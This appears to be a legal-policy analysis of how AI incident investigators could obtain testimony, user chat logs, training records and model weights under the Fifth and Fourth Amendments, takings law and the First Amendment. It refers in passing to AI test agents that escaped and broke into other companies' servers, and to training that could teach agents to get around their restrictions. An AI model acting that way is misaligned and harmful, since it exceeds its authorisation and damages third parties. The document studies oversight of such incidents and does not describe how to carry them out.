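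The rule also covers contracts. A New York law canceled the public contracts of anyone who refused to testify about them or to waive immunity from prosecution, and barred that person from new ones for five years. After two architects refused to sign waivers for a grand jury, the Court struck the law down in *Lefkowitz v. Turley* (1973), but added that a state may insist on answers if it promises not to use them in a criminal case. In a 1968 police case, it had suggested that a city could fire an officer for refusing to answer narrow questions about his work, provided it did not make him give up his immunity.

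A license condition therefore cannot require engineers to waive the privilege in order to work for a licensed developer. Companies, however, have no such privilege. In *George Campbell Painting Corp. v. Reid* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld on that ground a New York housing authority's decision to cancel a painting company's contracts after its president refused to waive immunity. Congress could cite that case to support a law suspending a developer's license whenever one of its engineers refused to answer.

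Such a law would backfire. A developer about to lose its license would tell the engineer to talk or leave. A private employer may normally do that, but courts look at whether the government is behind the threat. In 2006 a federal judge in New York threw out statements by two people from the accounting firm KPMG because the firm had threatened them under pressure from prosecutors. In 2019 another judge there found that the government had in effect directed Deutsche Bank's internal investigation, and that statements by a trader who faced dismissal if he stayed silent were therefore compelled. A license condition that pushed developers to fire silent engineers would be an even clearer case of government compulsion, since the pressure would come from the statute itself.

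An interview condition could avoid this problem if the license required the following.

1. The developer appoints a representative who reads the records, talks to the staff and answers for the company. The Supreme Court endorsed something close to this in *United States v. Kordel* (1970), which arose from written questions that the FDA had sent to a company. The company could not avoid them by assigning them to someone who would invoke the privilege.
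2. The developer names the people who built, tested and monitored the model, gives them time for interviews, and does not punish anyone for cooperating.
3. Each person may bring a lawyer and may decline any question whose answer could be incriminating. The license does not depend on whether anyone declines.
4. If the regulator needs an answer that someone has declined to give, it seeks an immunity order.

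The last step works because the privilege exists only while a person risks prosecution. Hale had immunity by statute, which was a separate reason he lost. Under current federal law, an agency such as the Commerce Department can, with the attorney general's approval, order a witness to testify. Prosecutors then may not use the answers, or anything they learn from them, against the witness, except in a case for perjury or a similar offense.

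Immunity can ruin a later prosecution. In 1990 an appeals court set aside Oliver North's convictions in the Iran-Contra affair because testimony he had given Congress under immunity might have influenced witnesses at his trial. The regulator should therefore consult prosecutors before seeking an order and keep the transcripts from them afterward. State agencies should take the same care, because federal prosecutors cannot use testimony that a state compelled.

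Most engineers would probably not need immunity. The main federal hacking law generally requires intent, and an engineer whose test agent escaped did not mean to break into anyone's servers. The people at risk are those who deleted logs or lied to investigators. The OpenAI researchers who spoke with METR about the Hugging Face break-in were not legally required to do so.

Someone who wants to invoke the privilege may still have to appear. Ralph de la Torre, then chief executive of Steward Health Care, defied a Senate committee's subpoena to appear. He argued that invoking the Fifth Amendment in writing was enough, according to Jenner & Block. The D.C. Circuit upheld the contempt finding against him this year and called his arguments "wholly meritless", according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Ex-Steward CEO's Contempt Charge*.

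### Users' conversations

The logs in the hypothetical case come from a test, like most of those in the Hugging Face case, so they would contain few if any customer conversations. If the agent had instead been working for a paying customer when it broke into the hosting company, its log would include the customer's instructions and any files it had opened for that customer. The regulator might also want other customers' sessions, to see whether the model had done the same thing elsewhere. Chat logs can contain a medical history or a draft letter to a spouse, which are more sensitive than the guest names and car details in a hotel register like the one in *Patel*.

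The main federal statute here is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. Congress passed it to protect electronic messages held by service providers where the Fourth Amendment might not, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022). It covers electronic communication services, which let people send and receive messages, and remote computing services, which store or process data for the public. These providers generally may not disclose the contents of communications, with exceptions such as user consent or a life-threatening emergency.

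A government agency can compel disclosure of the contents of messages with a warrant. For messages stored for more than 180 days, the Act also lets the agency use a subpoena if it notifies the customer (McCutcheon, 2024). That provision is now doubtful. In 2010 the Sixth Circuit held in *United States v. Warshak* that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for the contents of email, and large providers have insisted on warrants since then.

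No appellate court appears to have decided whether the Act covers chatbots. Pfefferkorn's *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (2026) makes a good case that it does. For over 20 years, courts have treated the data that passes between a browser and a website as electronic communications, even though the recipient is a machine, and they have treated search queries as contents. A prompt looks like a search query, and the reply is information about the substance of the exchange. Pfefferkorn also points to a warrant served on OpenAI in which a Homeland Security agent cited the Act, though she concedes that he may have reused a template. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* describes a panel of lawyers who agreed that the Act probably covers many chatbots.

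The case against coverage depends on how companies use the data. The Act protects data in a remote computing service only if the provider may not access it for purposes beyond storage and processing. In 2024 a California appeals court held that the Act did not cover Snap and Meta because their terms let them use customers' messages for their own business. The state's supreme court agreed to review that ruling. The same argument would apply to a developer that trains its models on chats. But Congress wrote the definitions broadly so that they would outlast the technology of 1986, according to Lawfare. A reading that excludes most modern services seems hard to reconcile with that aim.

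If the Act does apply, it creates a gap that few people drafting AI bills seem to have noticed. The warrant it requires of federal agencies is an ordinary criminal one, which needs probable cause to believe that the search will find evidence of a crime. An AI agent can break into a server without anyone having committed a crime, in which case the regulator cannot get that warrant, and an administrative warrant would not satisfy the Act. Congress could fix this by adding a special court order for AI incidents, but a state could not, because the Act overrides conflicting state law. A license condition in New York or California might therefore require a developer to hand over conversations that federal law forbids it to disclose.

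### *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*

Congress can amend the Act, but it can't override the Fourth Amendment, which the Supreme Court has been extending to data that companies hold. Under the older rule, known as the third-party doctrine, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a business, such as bank records or the phone numbers they dial. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the FBI had obtained months of location records on a robbery suspect from his phone company, using a court order that required less than probable cause. Five justices held that this was a search and that the government generally needs a warrant for such records. They rejected the view that an order to a company only has to meet the low standard for a subpoena. A regulator that can subpoena a developer's own records with little justification therefore can't assume that it can obtain users' conversations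 the same way.

The Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a man robbed a Virginia credit union in 2019, police got a warrant ordering Google to identify phones within 150 meters of the building around the time of the robbery. Google first supplied anonymized data on all of them, then more data on a shorter list that officers chose, and finally the names behind three accounts, one of which belonged to Okello Chatrie. Six justices held that getting his location data was a search, even though it covered only two hours and he had turned the tracking feature on.

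Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", as quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Court compared the location data to emails, documents and calendars, which a user sees as his own even when Google stores them. A conversation with a chatbot would fit that list. The Court left the lower courts to decide whether the warrant was valid, according to Paul Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*.

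Before the ruling, Pfefferkorn predicted that *Chatrie* would not settle the question for AI, because courts had often read *Carpenter* narrowly. It is hardest to settle for agents, which incident investigations are likely to involve. The Perkins Coie panel suggested that a user may have a weaker privacy claim when an agent passes data through several companies' tools.

A developer might try to solve the problem by amending its terms of service to make every user agree to disclosure after a serious incident. That would again be implied consent, one step further removed. The Court in *Chatrie* refused to treat a user's choice to switch on a feature as giving up his privacy. A clear notice could still be worth requiring, since it would let people decide what to type.

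### The order for 20 million chats

The copyright suits against OpenAI show how a court handles a demand for conversations in bulk. The New York Times and other news organizations wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. They first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, later asked the court for 120 million, and then accepted 20 million. OpenAI then objected to handing over the whole sample. It proposed searching the sample for conversations involving the plaintiffs' work and analyzing the rest with classifiers, programs that sort text without a person reading it.

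OpenAI (2025) told the district court that, by the plaintiffs' own estimate, 0.001 to 0.006 percent of conversations had any particular relevance to their claims. In a sample of 20 million, that is 200 to 1,200 conversations. OpenAI also argued that removing names, contact details and account numbers doesn't make a conversation private again if the user discussed his finances or immigration status. Its sharpest point was that the court had refused to make the Times hand over its own staff's chat logs.

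Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chat logs, finding that even unrelated chats could bear on its fair use defense. District Judge Sidney Stein affirmed her orders on January 5, 2026. According to The National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026), Stein thought that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order limiting who could see the material were enough to protect users. He also noted that users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI. He reviewed Wang's rulings deferentially, asking only whether they were clearly erroneous or contrary to law, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs.

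A regulator should be careful about relying on this. The orders covered private parties' access to evidence in civil lawsuits, not what the government may read without a warrant. OpenAI's December brief cited no statute, so it did not raise the Stored Communications Act. The remark about voluntary submission also looks weaker since *Chatrie*.

The dispute also showed that old conversations can be hard to search. OpenAI compresses them, and in that form it can search only a few details, such as the date. To find every chat that mentions the Times, it would first have to decompress billions of them. A license condition could require developers to index their logs by model version, time, agent and tools used, so that investigators could retrieve one session without opening anyone else's.

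### Sampling, redaction and warrants

Sampling works well for measuring how often a model misbehaves. If it misbehaves in one conversation out of 10,000, a random sample of 50,000 will include at least one example more than 99 percent of the time, so a regulator would rarely need close to 20 million conversations. But a random sample is no use for finding out what happened in one particular session. And after *Chatrie*, taking even a small amount of data is still a search.

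Redaction works best on details that investigators don't need. An agent's log makes little sense without the instructions and files the agent was acting on, and those are often the private part. A developer that strips out "personal" material could also remove the embarrassing parts, so a neutral reviewer should do the redacting on the developer's premises, with the unredacted original preserved.

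A judge's order for specified conversations protects users best and adds little burden when the regulator knows which session it wants. In most incidents it will, because investigators start with one agent and a known time. Often they could do without the order by asking the customer, since the Act allows disclosure with a user's consent, and a customer whose agent has gone wrong may well want an investigation.

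The harder request is for everyone else's sessions. The regulator could borrow the stages from *Chatrie*, with a judge rather than the investigators approving each one. The developer would first run a classifier across its logs and report only how many sessions show the same behavior. A court might still treat that as a search, since the developer would be acting on the government's instructions, but no official would have read a conversation. If the count justified it, the judge could let the regulator read a few redacted sessions, and would require a further showing before the regulator learned any user's name.

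The statute would also have to restrict what investigators do with the conversations they read. Some conversations will mention drugs, tax evasion or immigration violations that have nothing to do with the incident. If the regulator could pass these to the police, the government could use an AI accident to read the chats of people it doesn't suspect of anything.

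## Trade secrets and the limits on what a license may demand

Engineers and users can object that they never accepted the license condition, but the developer did accept it, so it has to argue that the government had no right to impose it. Its best argument is that trade secrets, which usually include model weights and training records, are private property, and the government must pay when it takes private property. The developer would say that the government can't avoid paying by making disclosure a condition of the license.

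### The problem with conditions

A simple reply to the developer is that if the government may refuse a license altogether, it should be able to offer one on terms, since an applicant who dislikes the terms is no worse off than under a ban. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, was the best-known defender of this argument. As a Massachusetts judge in 1892, he ruled against a policeman who had lost his job over political activity, because the man had "no constitutional right to be a policeman".

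The Supreme Court rejected that logic as a general rule in *Frost v. Railroad Commission* (1926). A California trucking firm hauled citrus fruit under a private contract. The state would let it use the highways for business only if it became a common carrier, a company that serves the whole public under state regulation. California could not have forced that change directly. The majority assumed that the state could keep trucking businesses off its roads but held, over Holmes's dissent, that it could not use that power to make them give up a constitutional right. The majority reasoned that if a state could make people give up one right in exchange for a favor, it could make them give up every right.

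A year after *Frost*, in *Hess*, the justices let Massachusetts treat driving as consent to lawsuits over road accidents. The two decisions are compatible because the Massachusetts condition dealt with a danger that drivers create, while the *Frost* majority thought California mainly wanted to protect common carriers from competition.

Most license conditions are fair, but some amount to a kind of extortion. Courts have worked most on telling the two apart in disputes over building permits.

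### What a building permit may cost

The Nollans wanted to build a larger house on their beachfront lot in California. The state's coastal commission agreed on the condition that they let the public walk across their part of the beach, arguing that the new house would block the view of the ocean from the road. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), the Supreme Court ruled for the Nollans because a path along the sand would not help people on the road see the ocean. A permit condition is valid if it serves the same purpose that refusing the permit would serve. Justice Scalia compared the commission to a state that bans shouting fire in a crowded theater but exempts anyone who pays $100 to the treasury. The exemption makes the ban less restrictive, but the payment does not make the audience safer.

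*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added a limit on how much the government may demand. Dolan wanted to enlarge her plumbing and electrical supply store in Oregon. The city required her to give up land along a creek for a public greenway, and a strip for a bicycle path. The justices found that these demands were connected to the flooding and traffic a bigger store might cause, but that the city had not shown they were roughly proportional to those effects. The city never explained, for instance, why land kept undeveloped to prevent floods also had to be open to the public.

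Later cases closed off ways around these requirements. Commentaries on NY Real Property Law's *Leveling the Playing Field* recounts how a Florida water district denied a landowner named Koontz a permit after he refused either to shrink his project or to pay for improvements on public land. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the Supreme Court applied the same test to demands for money and let Koontz sue even though he had refused the demands and given up nothing.

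California courts had also exempted conditions that a legislature imposed on everyone, but not ones that officials negotiated case by case, according to Ballard Spahr (2024). George Sheetz had to pay a traffic fee from a fixed schedule to put a small prefabricated home on his land. In *Sheetz v. El Dorado County* (2024), a unanimous Supreme Court removed the exemption but left open how closely a fee for a whole class of builders must match each builder's effects. Congress therefore could not defend an AI license condition merely on the ground that it was written into a statute.

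The majority in *Birchfield* treated this test as the same in substance as the Fourth Amendment's reasonableness requirement, so logs, training records and weights would rank in much the same order under a property claim as under a search claim. A property claim also raises the questions of whether the government must pay and what it may do with the files afterward.

### Which AI files are trade secrets

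A trade secret is business information that its owner keeps secret and that gives the owner an advantage over competitors who don't have it. Weights that a developer runs only on its own computers fit this definition well. A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download would have no trade secret objection to giving them to a regulator, although it might still have one for its training records. Those records would often qualify, since a list of data sources or failed experiments could save a rival months of work. Logs are a weaker case, because much of their content belongs to customers or describes events that outsiders already know about.

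### Monsanto's pesticide data

The leading case on trade secrets and licenses is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). A company cannot sell a pesticide in the United States without registering it with the Environmental Protection Agency, and its application must include research and test data. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it submitted. In 1978 Congress let the agency use one company's data when it considered a competitor's application, and let it release most of the safety data to the public. Monsanto sued, arguing that Congress had taken its trade secrets without compensation and could not constitutionally require companies to give up such secrets in order to register a pesticide.

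The justices agreed that trade secrets are property, so the government must pay for taking them. They then asked what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted its data. That depended on the date of submission, because Congress had changed the law twice.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | The law at the time | Taking if the EPA later shared or published it? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | No promise of confidentiality in the pesticide law | No |
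| October 22, 1972, to September 30, 1978 | Explicit promise to protect data designated as trade secrets | Yes, unless Monsanto received adequate compensation |
| After September 30, 1978 | Temporary exclusive use or payment from rivals, with publication of most safety data allowed | No |

The ruling on data submitted after 1978 is the best authority for the AI proposal. Monsanto knew the terms and submitted the data to get the registration. The justices held that this was not a taking, as long as the conditions were "rationally related to a legitimate Government interest". In a footnote, they observed that Monsanto could keep its secrets by selling a pesticide only in foreign markets. They also inferred that Monsanto found the bargain worthwhile, since it kept submitting data after Congress changed the terms.

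The ruling on the data from 1972 to 1978 protects companies because the government had promised secrecy in those years and had to compensate them if it broke that promise. Even then, Monsanto could not stop the agency from using the data and could only sue for compensation afterward.

*Monsanto* supports a demand for safety records much better than a demand for weights. The dispute was over test results, and the Justice Department (1984) told the Court in its brief that the law left trade secret protection for formulas and manufacturing processes unaffected. A developer's records of how a model behaved in safety tests closely resemble what Monsanto submitted. Weights are closer to the formula, and a rival that obtained them could use them without a factory.

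### Cigarettes and raisins

In 1996 Massachusetts required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of every brand, in order of quantity. The state would publish the information if doing so "could reduce risks to public health" and if its attorney general advised that publication would not be an unconstitutional taking. The companies sued before handing over any lists. They had spent millions developing their formulas, and some of the brands were worth billions. They had tried to copy one another's products and failed, but a ranked list of ingredients would have made copying much easier.

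The First Circuit blocked the law by two votes to one in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). Judge Juan Torruella thought that a benefit that only "could" occur did not justify destroying the secrets. He distinguished *Monsanto* because pesticide companies received a registration, a period of exclusive use, and a system for charging rivals. Massachusetts offered only permission to sell a legal product, which he did not consider a government benefit. Judge Bruce Selya agreed with the result because the companies reasonably expected to keep their secrets and the law forced them to choose between those secrets and a lucrative market. Selya did not join Torruella's opinion, so its reasoning about benefits has less authority than the result.

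Judge Kermit Lipez, in dissent, would have upheld the law because it was not unconstitutional in every application. The state might publish only a few harmful ingredients, and its regulations gave companies 60 days' notice and a chance to go to court before it published anything.

Torruella and Selya agreed that a company that hands over its secrets without a promise of confidentiality can't complain later about losing them. An AI developer that objects to a disclosure condition would therefore be wise to sue before submitting any files, and preferably before accepting the license.

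The Supreme Court returned to the question in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). A federal program to stabilize prices required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for the government in some years, free of charge. The share was 47 percent in one season and 30 percent in the next. Marvin and Laura Horne refused and turned away the government's trucks. The government fined them about $480,000, the market value of the raisins, plus a penalty of just over $200,000.

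Eight justices held that the program took the raisins, and that the government could not excuse this by calling participation in the raisin market voluntary. The government had suggested that growers who disliked the rule could sell their grapes for wine. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that "Let them sell wine" was probably not much comfort. Selling produce, he wrote, is not a "special governmental benefit that the Government may hold hostage". He distinguished *Monsanto* because it concerned a permit to sell hazardous chemicals. *The right to use your property isn't a privilege the government can force you to pay for*, a Pacific Legal Foundation essay, quotes the passage.

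Justice Sotomayor, the only dissenter on this point, thought the government could make people give up certain property interests as a condition of entering a regulated market. Her view would have strongly favored an AI regulator, but the Court rejected it.

### Inspections as a license condition

California once let union organizers enter farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, to talk to workers. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), six Supreme Court justices held that this was a physical taking, so the state had to pay even though each visit was short. Justice Stephen Breyer warned in dissent that the ruling endangered ordinary government inspections, such as those of food products and preschools, according to a blog post from Lewis & Clark Law School.

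Roberts, writing for the majority, answered that the government may require access as a condition of a permit, license or registration. He wrote that reasonable health and safety inspections should easily satisfy the requirements of connection and rough proportionality. He gave pesticides, hydroelectric projects, drugs and nuclear materials as examples, and cited *Monsanto*. Even the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supported the farms, told the Court that admitting inspectors is frequently a reasonable condition of a license.

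This exception is the best support in property law for letting investigators test a model on the developer's premises, but its limits are unclear. A post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, argues that the exception brings back the kind of balancing test that the majority claimed to avoid. Sachs (2022) argues in *Safety, Health, and Union Access in Cedar Point Nursery* that the union rule should have qualified for the exception, because California adopted it to end violent labor conflict and because the resulting contracts protected workers from pesticides. If he is right, the outcome depends heavily on how judges describe a condition's purpose. An AI statute should therefore state its purpose and explain how each kind of file it requires serves that purpose.

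The exception also covers access, but taking a copy goes further. In 2023 the appeals court in Washington, D.C., held in *Valancourt Books v. Garland* that the government could not demand free copies of a small publisher's books for the Library of Congress under threat of fines. The publisher received nothing in return, because its copyright no longer depended on depositing copies. The case differs from AI licensing, where the developer would receive a license and the copy would be of model weights rather than a printed book. Even so, a regulator could not assume that it may keep a free copy just because the developer still has the original.

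Courts have not settled which test applies to trade secrets. *Monsanto* required only a rational connection to a legitimate purpose, and Torruella declined to add rough proportionality because the Supreme Court had applied it only to land. Since then, the justices have extended proportionality to demands for money in *Koontz*, and in *Cedar Point* they cited *Monsanto* as an example of proportionality. Both cases involved land, however. A cautious drafter would write the AI condition to pass the stricter test.

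### Is deploying AI a privilege?

Supporters of licensing would argue that the hazards of frontier models make them much more like Monsanto's pesticides than the Hornes' raisins. Frontier models have already broken into other companies' servers. Nobody has a right to sell a dangerous product on whatever terms he likes, and the government may make the seller reveal what he knows about the danger. If Congress could keep such a model off the market, permission to sell it in return for records of its failures is a real benefit to the developer. The license also lets the developer tell customers that its model passed a government review, and the developer won't have to compete with companies that skipped one.

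Opponents would point to Torruella's holding that permission to sell tobacco was not a benefit a state could exchange for trade secrets, even though tobacco is heavily regulated and far deadlier than AI has been so far. Companies have written and sold software for decades without asking permission, and the White House insisted in July that no permission was needed to release GPT-5.6. If passing a licensing law were enough to turn a trade into a privilege, Congress could ban any business and then make its owners give up rights to resume it, which is what the majority in *Frost* feared. A company that has raised billions of dollars to build frontier models can't realistically leave the American market, so its choice is much closer to the Hornes' than to that of a chemical company with many other products.

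The licensing side has the better argument for the most capable models, but only if the condition concerns the hazard. In *Cedar Point*, the justices accepted inspection as a condition of licenses for drug makers and hydroelectric companies, even though these are private businesses. They did not need to decide that making drugs is a gift from the state, because the inspections related to a public risk. By the same reasoning, the opponents are right about ordinary software, and a law requiring a license for every chatbot would be much harder to defend.

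Congress could also rely less on the privilege argument by giving developers a benefit beyond permission to deploy. Monsanto received temporary exclusivity for its data. A licensed AI developer might get a uniform federal standard in place of conflicting state rules, or a limit on damages for incidents it promptly disclosed. Safety advocates would dislike both benefits, which may not be worth granting, but either would make the exchange more like Monsanto's. A bare registration requirement, like New York's, gives a developer little more than Massachusetts gave the tobacco companies.

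### Confidential disclosure and publication

*Philip Morris* is less of a threat to the AI proposal than it first appears, because the companies objected to having their ingredients published. They had already complied without complaint when Texas required them to report each brand's ingredients to the state in order of quantity, because Texas law barred the state from releasing trade secrets.

Publishing a trade secret destroys it, but disclosing it to a regulator with a duty of secrecy does not, because competitors still don't have it. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor relied on this difference in her partial dissent in *Monsanto*, where she wrote that a company that agrees to let an agency use its data internally has not necessarily agreed to publication. The difference also affects compensation, which courts generally measure by what the owner lost. A developer whose weights never left a secure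 facility would have trouble proving much of a loss.

The statute needs its own promise of confidentiality. A general federal law makes it a crime for government employees to disclose trade secrets without authorization, but the Supreme Court held in *Monsanto* that this law did not guarantee companies confidentiality. Legislators have a short-run financial incentive to omit the promise, because the government would then owe nothing if it later published the files. But developers would probably challenge such a statute before complying, as the tobacco companies did. A firm promise would make the condition easier to uphold, though the government would owe compensation if it broke that promise.

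A regulator's promise of confidentiality would not stop hackers from stealing its copy of the weights, however. If the weights were stolen, the developer might not have a takings claim, since courts usually treat accidental losses as torts. This is another reason to prefer testing on the developer's premises.

Confidentiality need not cover the investigators' conclusions. A footnote in *Monsanto* explains that a company does not lose a trade secret when disclosure reveals its product's harmful side effects and sales fall, because the loss comes from customers knowing more about the product. Investigators could therefore report that a model tends to break into outside systems, and how often, without compensating the developer for canceled contracts. They would have to be more careful in explaining why, since a detailed account of the training could help rivals. xAI has sued California over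 a law that requires developers to publish information about their training data.

### Models already on the market

Congress could probably require developers to accept disclosure after future incidents if they want to keep an existing model on the market. A developer that had already been selling a model for two years when the licensing law passed would say that the new condition defeats the expectations it had when it invested under the old rules. *Monsanto* mostly weighs against that argument. The company had been selling pesticides for years before the law changed in 1978, and the Court still held it to the new terms for any data it submitted afterward.

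A developer would have a stronger case against the disclosure condition if the law took effect immediately. Torruella thought that a new statute could not by itself erase expectations based on long-standing trade secret law. A transition period of several months would give a developer time to decide whether to apply for a license or withdraw the model in an orderly way. The law should also specify whether investigators may demand training records from before it took effect. Investigators will often need these records, because an incident's cause may lie in training that ended years earlier.

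If officials promised confidentiality to companies that shared models under the voluntary 2026 framework, the files the government already holds would resemble the data Monsanto submitted between 1972 and 1978. Congress would then face claims for compensation if it opened those files to rivals or the public.

The law should also set a deadline for a developer to avoid disclosure by giving up its license. Massachusetts let tobacco companies avoid publication by withdrawing a brand after the state gave notice. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could end an investigation by retiring the model. A developer should be free to give up its license before an incident, but after one it has already benefited from the license and should still have to disclose.

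### All the weights after a minor incident

Suppose a developer's office assistant emails a few confidential files to the wrong customer. The regulator decides this is a serious incident and demands copies of the weights of all the company's models, including unreleased ones.

The regulator has an argument under the rational connection test in *Monsanto*, because more information about a company's models is always loosely related to safety. But it should lose under *Dolan*, because the unreleased models had nothing to do with the email, and a permanent copy of even one model is out of proportion to a mistake that the logs can probably explain. As in *Dolan*, the regulator would need to make a finding about this particular incident.

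*Koontz* would help both sides. A developer that refused the demand and lost its license could still challenge the demand, even though it had handed over nothing. But the majority also wrote that an agency that offers at least one lawful alternative has not imposed an unconstitutional condition. A regulator could therefore let the developer choose between delivering a copy of the model involved and allowing tests of it on the developer's own computers. If the testing option is lawful, the developer could not challenge the condition on the ground that requiring a copy asks for too much.

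### Sharing with rivals and intelligence agencies

In *Monsanto*, the justices accepted a law that let the EPA rely on one company's tests to approve another company's product, which saved the second company the cost of repeating them. Monsanto called this a taking for private benefit, but the justices deferred to Congress's view that it would increase competition. The law also required the second company to offer payment for the tests during a set period.

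An AI regulator could use that reasoning to share safety lessons. If an investigation found that a common training exercise taught agents to get around their restrictions, every frontier developer should hear about it. The statute should give developers notice that such lessons may be shared, and the regulator should leave out details that rivals don't need. But giving a rival the weights or the complete training records would wipe out the developer's advantage without making the public noticeably safer, and no court is likely to accept it as a proportionate condition. A regulator could also leak secrets by accident if it hired technical staff from a competing developer, so it would need strict rules on conflicts of interest.

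Sharing with an intelligence agency is harder to analyze than publication because competitors learn nothing. The pesticide law also let the EPA reveal formulas to other federal agencies that it consulted. The National Security Agency might be the best-qualified body to study a model that had broken into a company's servers. If it examined the weights to help explain the incident and then returned or deleted them, a court would probably uphold the condition.

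The agency might instead keep the model and use it to hack foreign networks. That use would be unrelated to the incident, and the government would not be paying the developer for it. In *Horne*, Roberts quoted an old patent case for the rule that the government cannot use a patented invention without compensation, any more than it can use private land. The same principle should apply to a model, and the developer could measure its loss by the license fee it did not receive. A statute could prevent the dispute by allowing other agencies to see the files only to assist the investigation and requiring a separate contract for any other use.

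## Free speech and the release of models

A developer could object to the license as censorship and to the disclosure duty as compelled speech. If a license condition takes a developer's trade secrets, the government can remedy that by paying for them, but payment would not make a First Amendment violation lawful.

### Licensing speech

A prior restraint is a ban on expression before it occurs. Courts are more hostile to these bans than to punishment afterward, because a ban can keep the public from ever hearing the speech. A licensing requirement can have the same effect if an official may refuse the license or never act on the application.

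Maryland once required theaters to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed one in Baltimore without submitting it, and the state convicted him even though it conceded that the board would have approved the film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction because an exhibitor who disagreed with the board had to appeal, couldn't show the film while he waited, and had no assurance of a quick ruling. The Court held that a censor must go to court and prove that a film is unprotected, that any ban before the court rules must be brief, and that the court must decide promptly.

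*City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988) concerned the discretion an Ohio city gave its mayor over newspaper racks on public sidewalks. He could refuse a permit just by stating that it was not in the public interest. A Cleveland newspaper sued without applying for a permit, and four of the seven justices who took part ruled in its favor. They reasoned that a newspaper that needs the mayor's approval every year may soften its coverage of him, and that this would be hard to prove. The newspaper therefore didn't have to show that the mayor had censored anyone. The majority did not extend this rule to every permit a publisher might need. A city can require a building permit for a new printing plant, for example, because building permits are poorly suited to censorship.

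An AI developer would compare its license to the newsrack permit, and the regulator would compare it to the building permit. Which comparison is better depends partly on whether a model counts as expression.

### Whether code and weights are speech

The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the federal government required a license to export encryption software and counted posting it online as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle as source code, which people write and read, and which other software translates into the object code that machines run. In 1999 two of three judges on a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for Bernstein. They held that the license was a prior restraint because cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas, and that it lacked the *Freedman* safeguards because officials had no firm deadline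 and courts could not review a refusal. The opinion is not binding because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case before more judges, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing.

Peter Junger, an Ohio law professor, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course on computers and the law. The government let him export a printed book that contained a program but not the same program in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, which it compared to a musical score that most people can't read. The court added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

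Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply these cases to approval regulation, under which the government must clear a model before its release. They conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run models, since engineers write, read and argue about them. They think it probably does not protect weights, which they liken to object code because nobody discusses trillions of numbers one by one and the numbers serve as instructions to a machine. They also write that the Ninth Circuit refused to treat object code as speech, but the *Bernstein* panel expressed no view on object code because Snuffle was in source code.

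Those who hold the contrary view have a good reply to the point about unreadable numbers. Nobody reads the bytes of a digital photograph either, and the First Amendment protects photographs. Researchers publish weights so that others can study and modify them, which looks a lot like scholarly exchange. Mark and Scher acknowledge the argument that a model's working parts can't be separated from the parts that let it produce language. Listeners also have rights. The Supreme Court has protected Americans who wanted to receive foreign propaganda in the mail, and people who want to read what a model writes could make a similar claim.

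Model weights differ from a photograph file, which reproduces something a person chose to show. Weights can produce answers nobody composed and, in an agent, actions nobody ordered. The Supreme Court has not decided whether weights are speech. Mark and Scher sensibly advise legislators to plan for a high level of protection, whatever they expect a court to decide.

Whether a model counts as speech may matter less than the purpose of the regulation. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit held that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but it upheld an order against posting the program because the order targeted what the program did to the disks. A year earlier, in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli*, the same court let regulators require the sellers of trading software to register. The sellers had told customers to follow the software's buy and sell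 signals without second-guessing them, so the court didn't treat the signals as protected speech. When an AI agent breaks into a server, its actions have even less to do with persuading a reader than those signals did.

### A license that doesn't judge the model

Mark and Scher expect courts to treat approval regulation as a prior restraint, which can be lawful if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and court review, and if the government justifies any refusal. That last condition fits badly with approval regulation, which generally makes the developer prove that its model is safe. In *FW/PBS v. City of Dallas* (1990), a case about licenses for adult businesses, three justices would have relaxed the government's burden because the city was reviewing the applicants and not the content of each film. A regulator that tests a model's answers before release seems closer to Maryland's film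 censors, who reviewed content.

The disclosure proposal is easier to defend than approval before release because officials don't have to judge the model in advance. A statute could require them to license, within a fixed number of days, any developer that identifies itself, registers its models and accepts the condition. If the agency missed the deadline, the developer could release its models anyway. Officials would then have almost none of the discretion that could concern a court under *Lakewood*. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would need much more careful drafting.

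Taking the license away raises a different question, which the Supreme Court addressed in *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986). New York authorities sought to close an adult bookstore for a year because customers were using it for prostitution. The Court found no First Amendment problem because the closure responded to conduct that had nothing to do with books. A regulator could make the same argument about a developer that refuses to hand over its logs. The analogy is imperfect because the bookstore's owner could sell the same books elsewhere, while a developer without a license couldn't lawfully release the model anywhere in the country. Suspending the license only for the model involved, and only until the developer complies, would reduce that difference.

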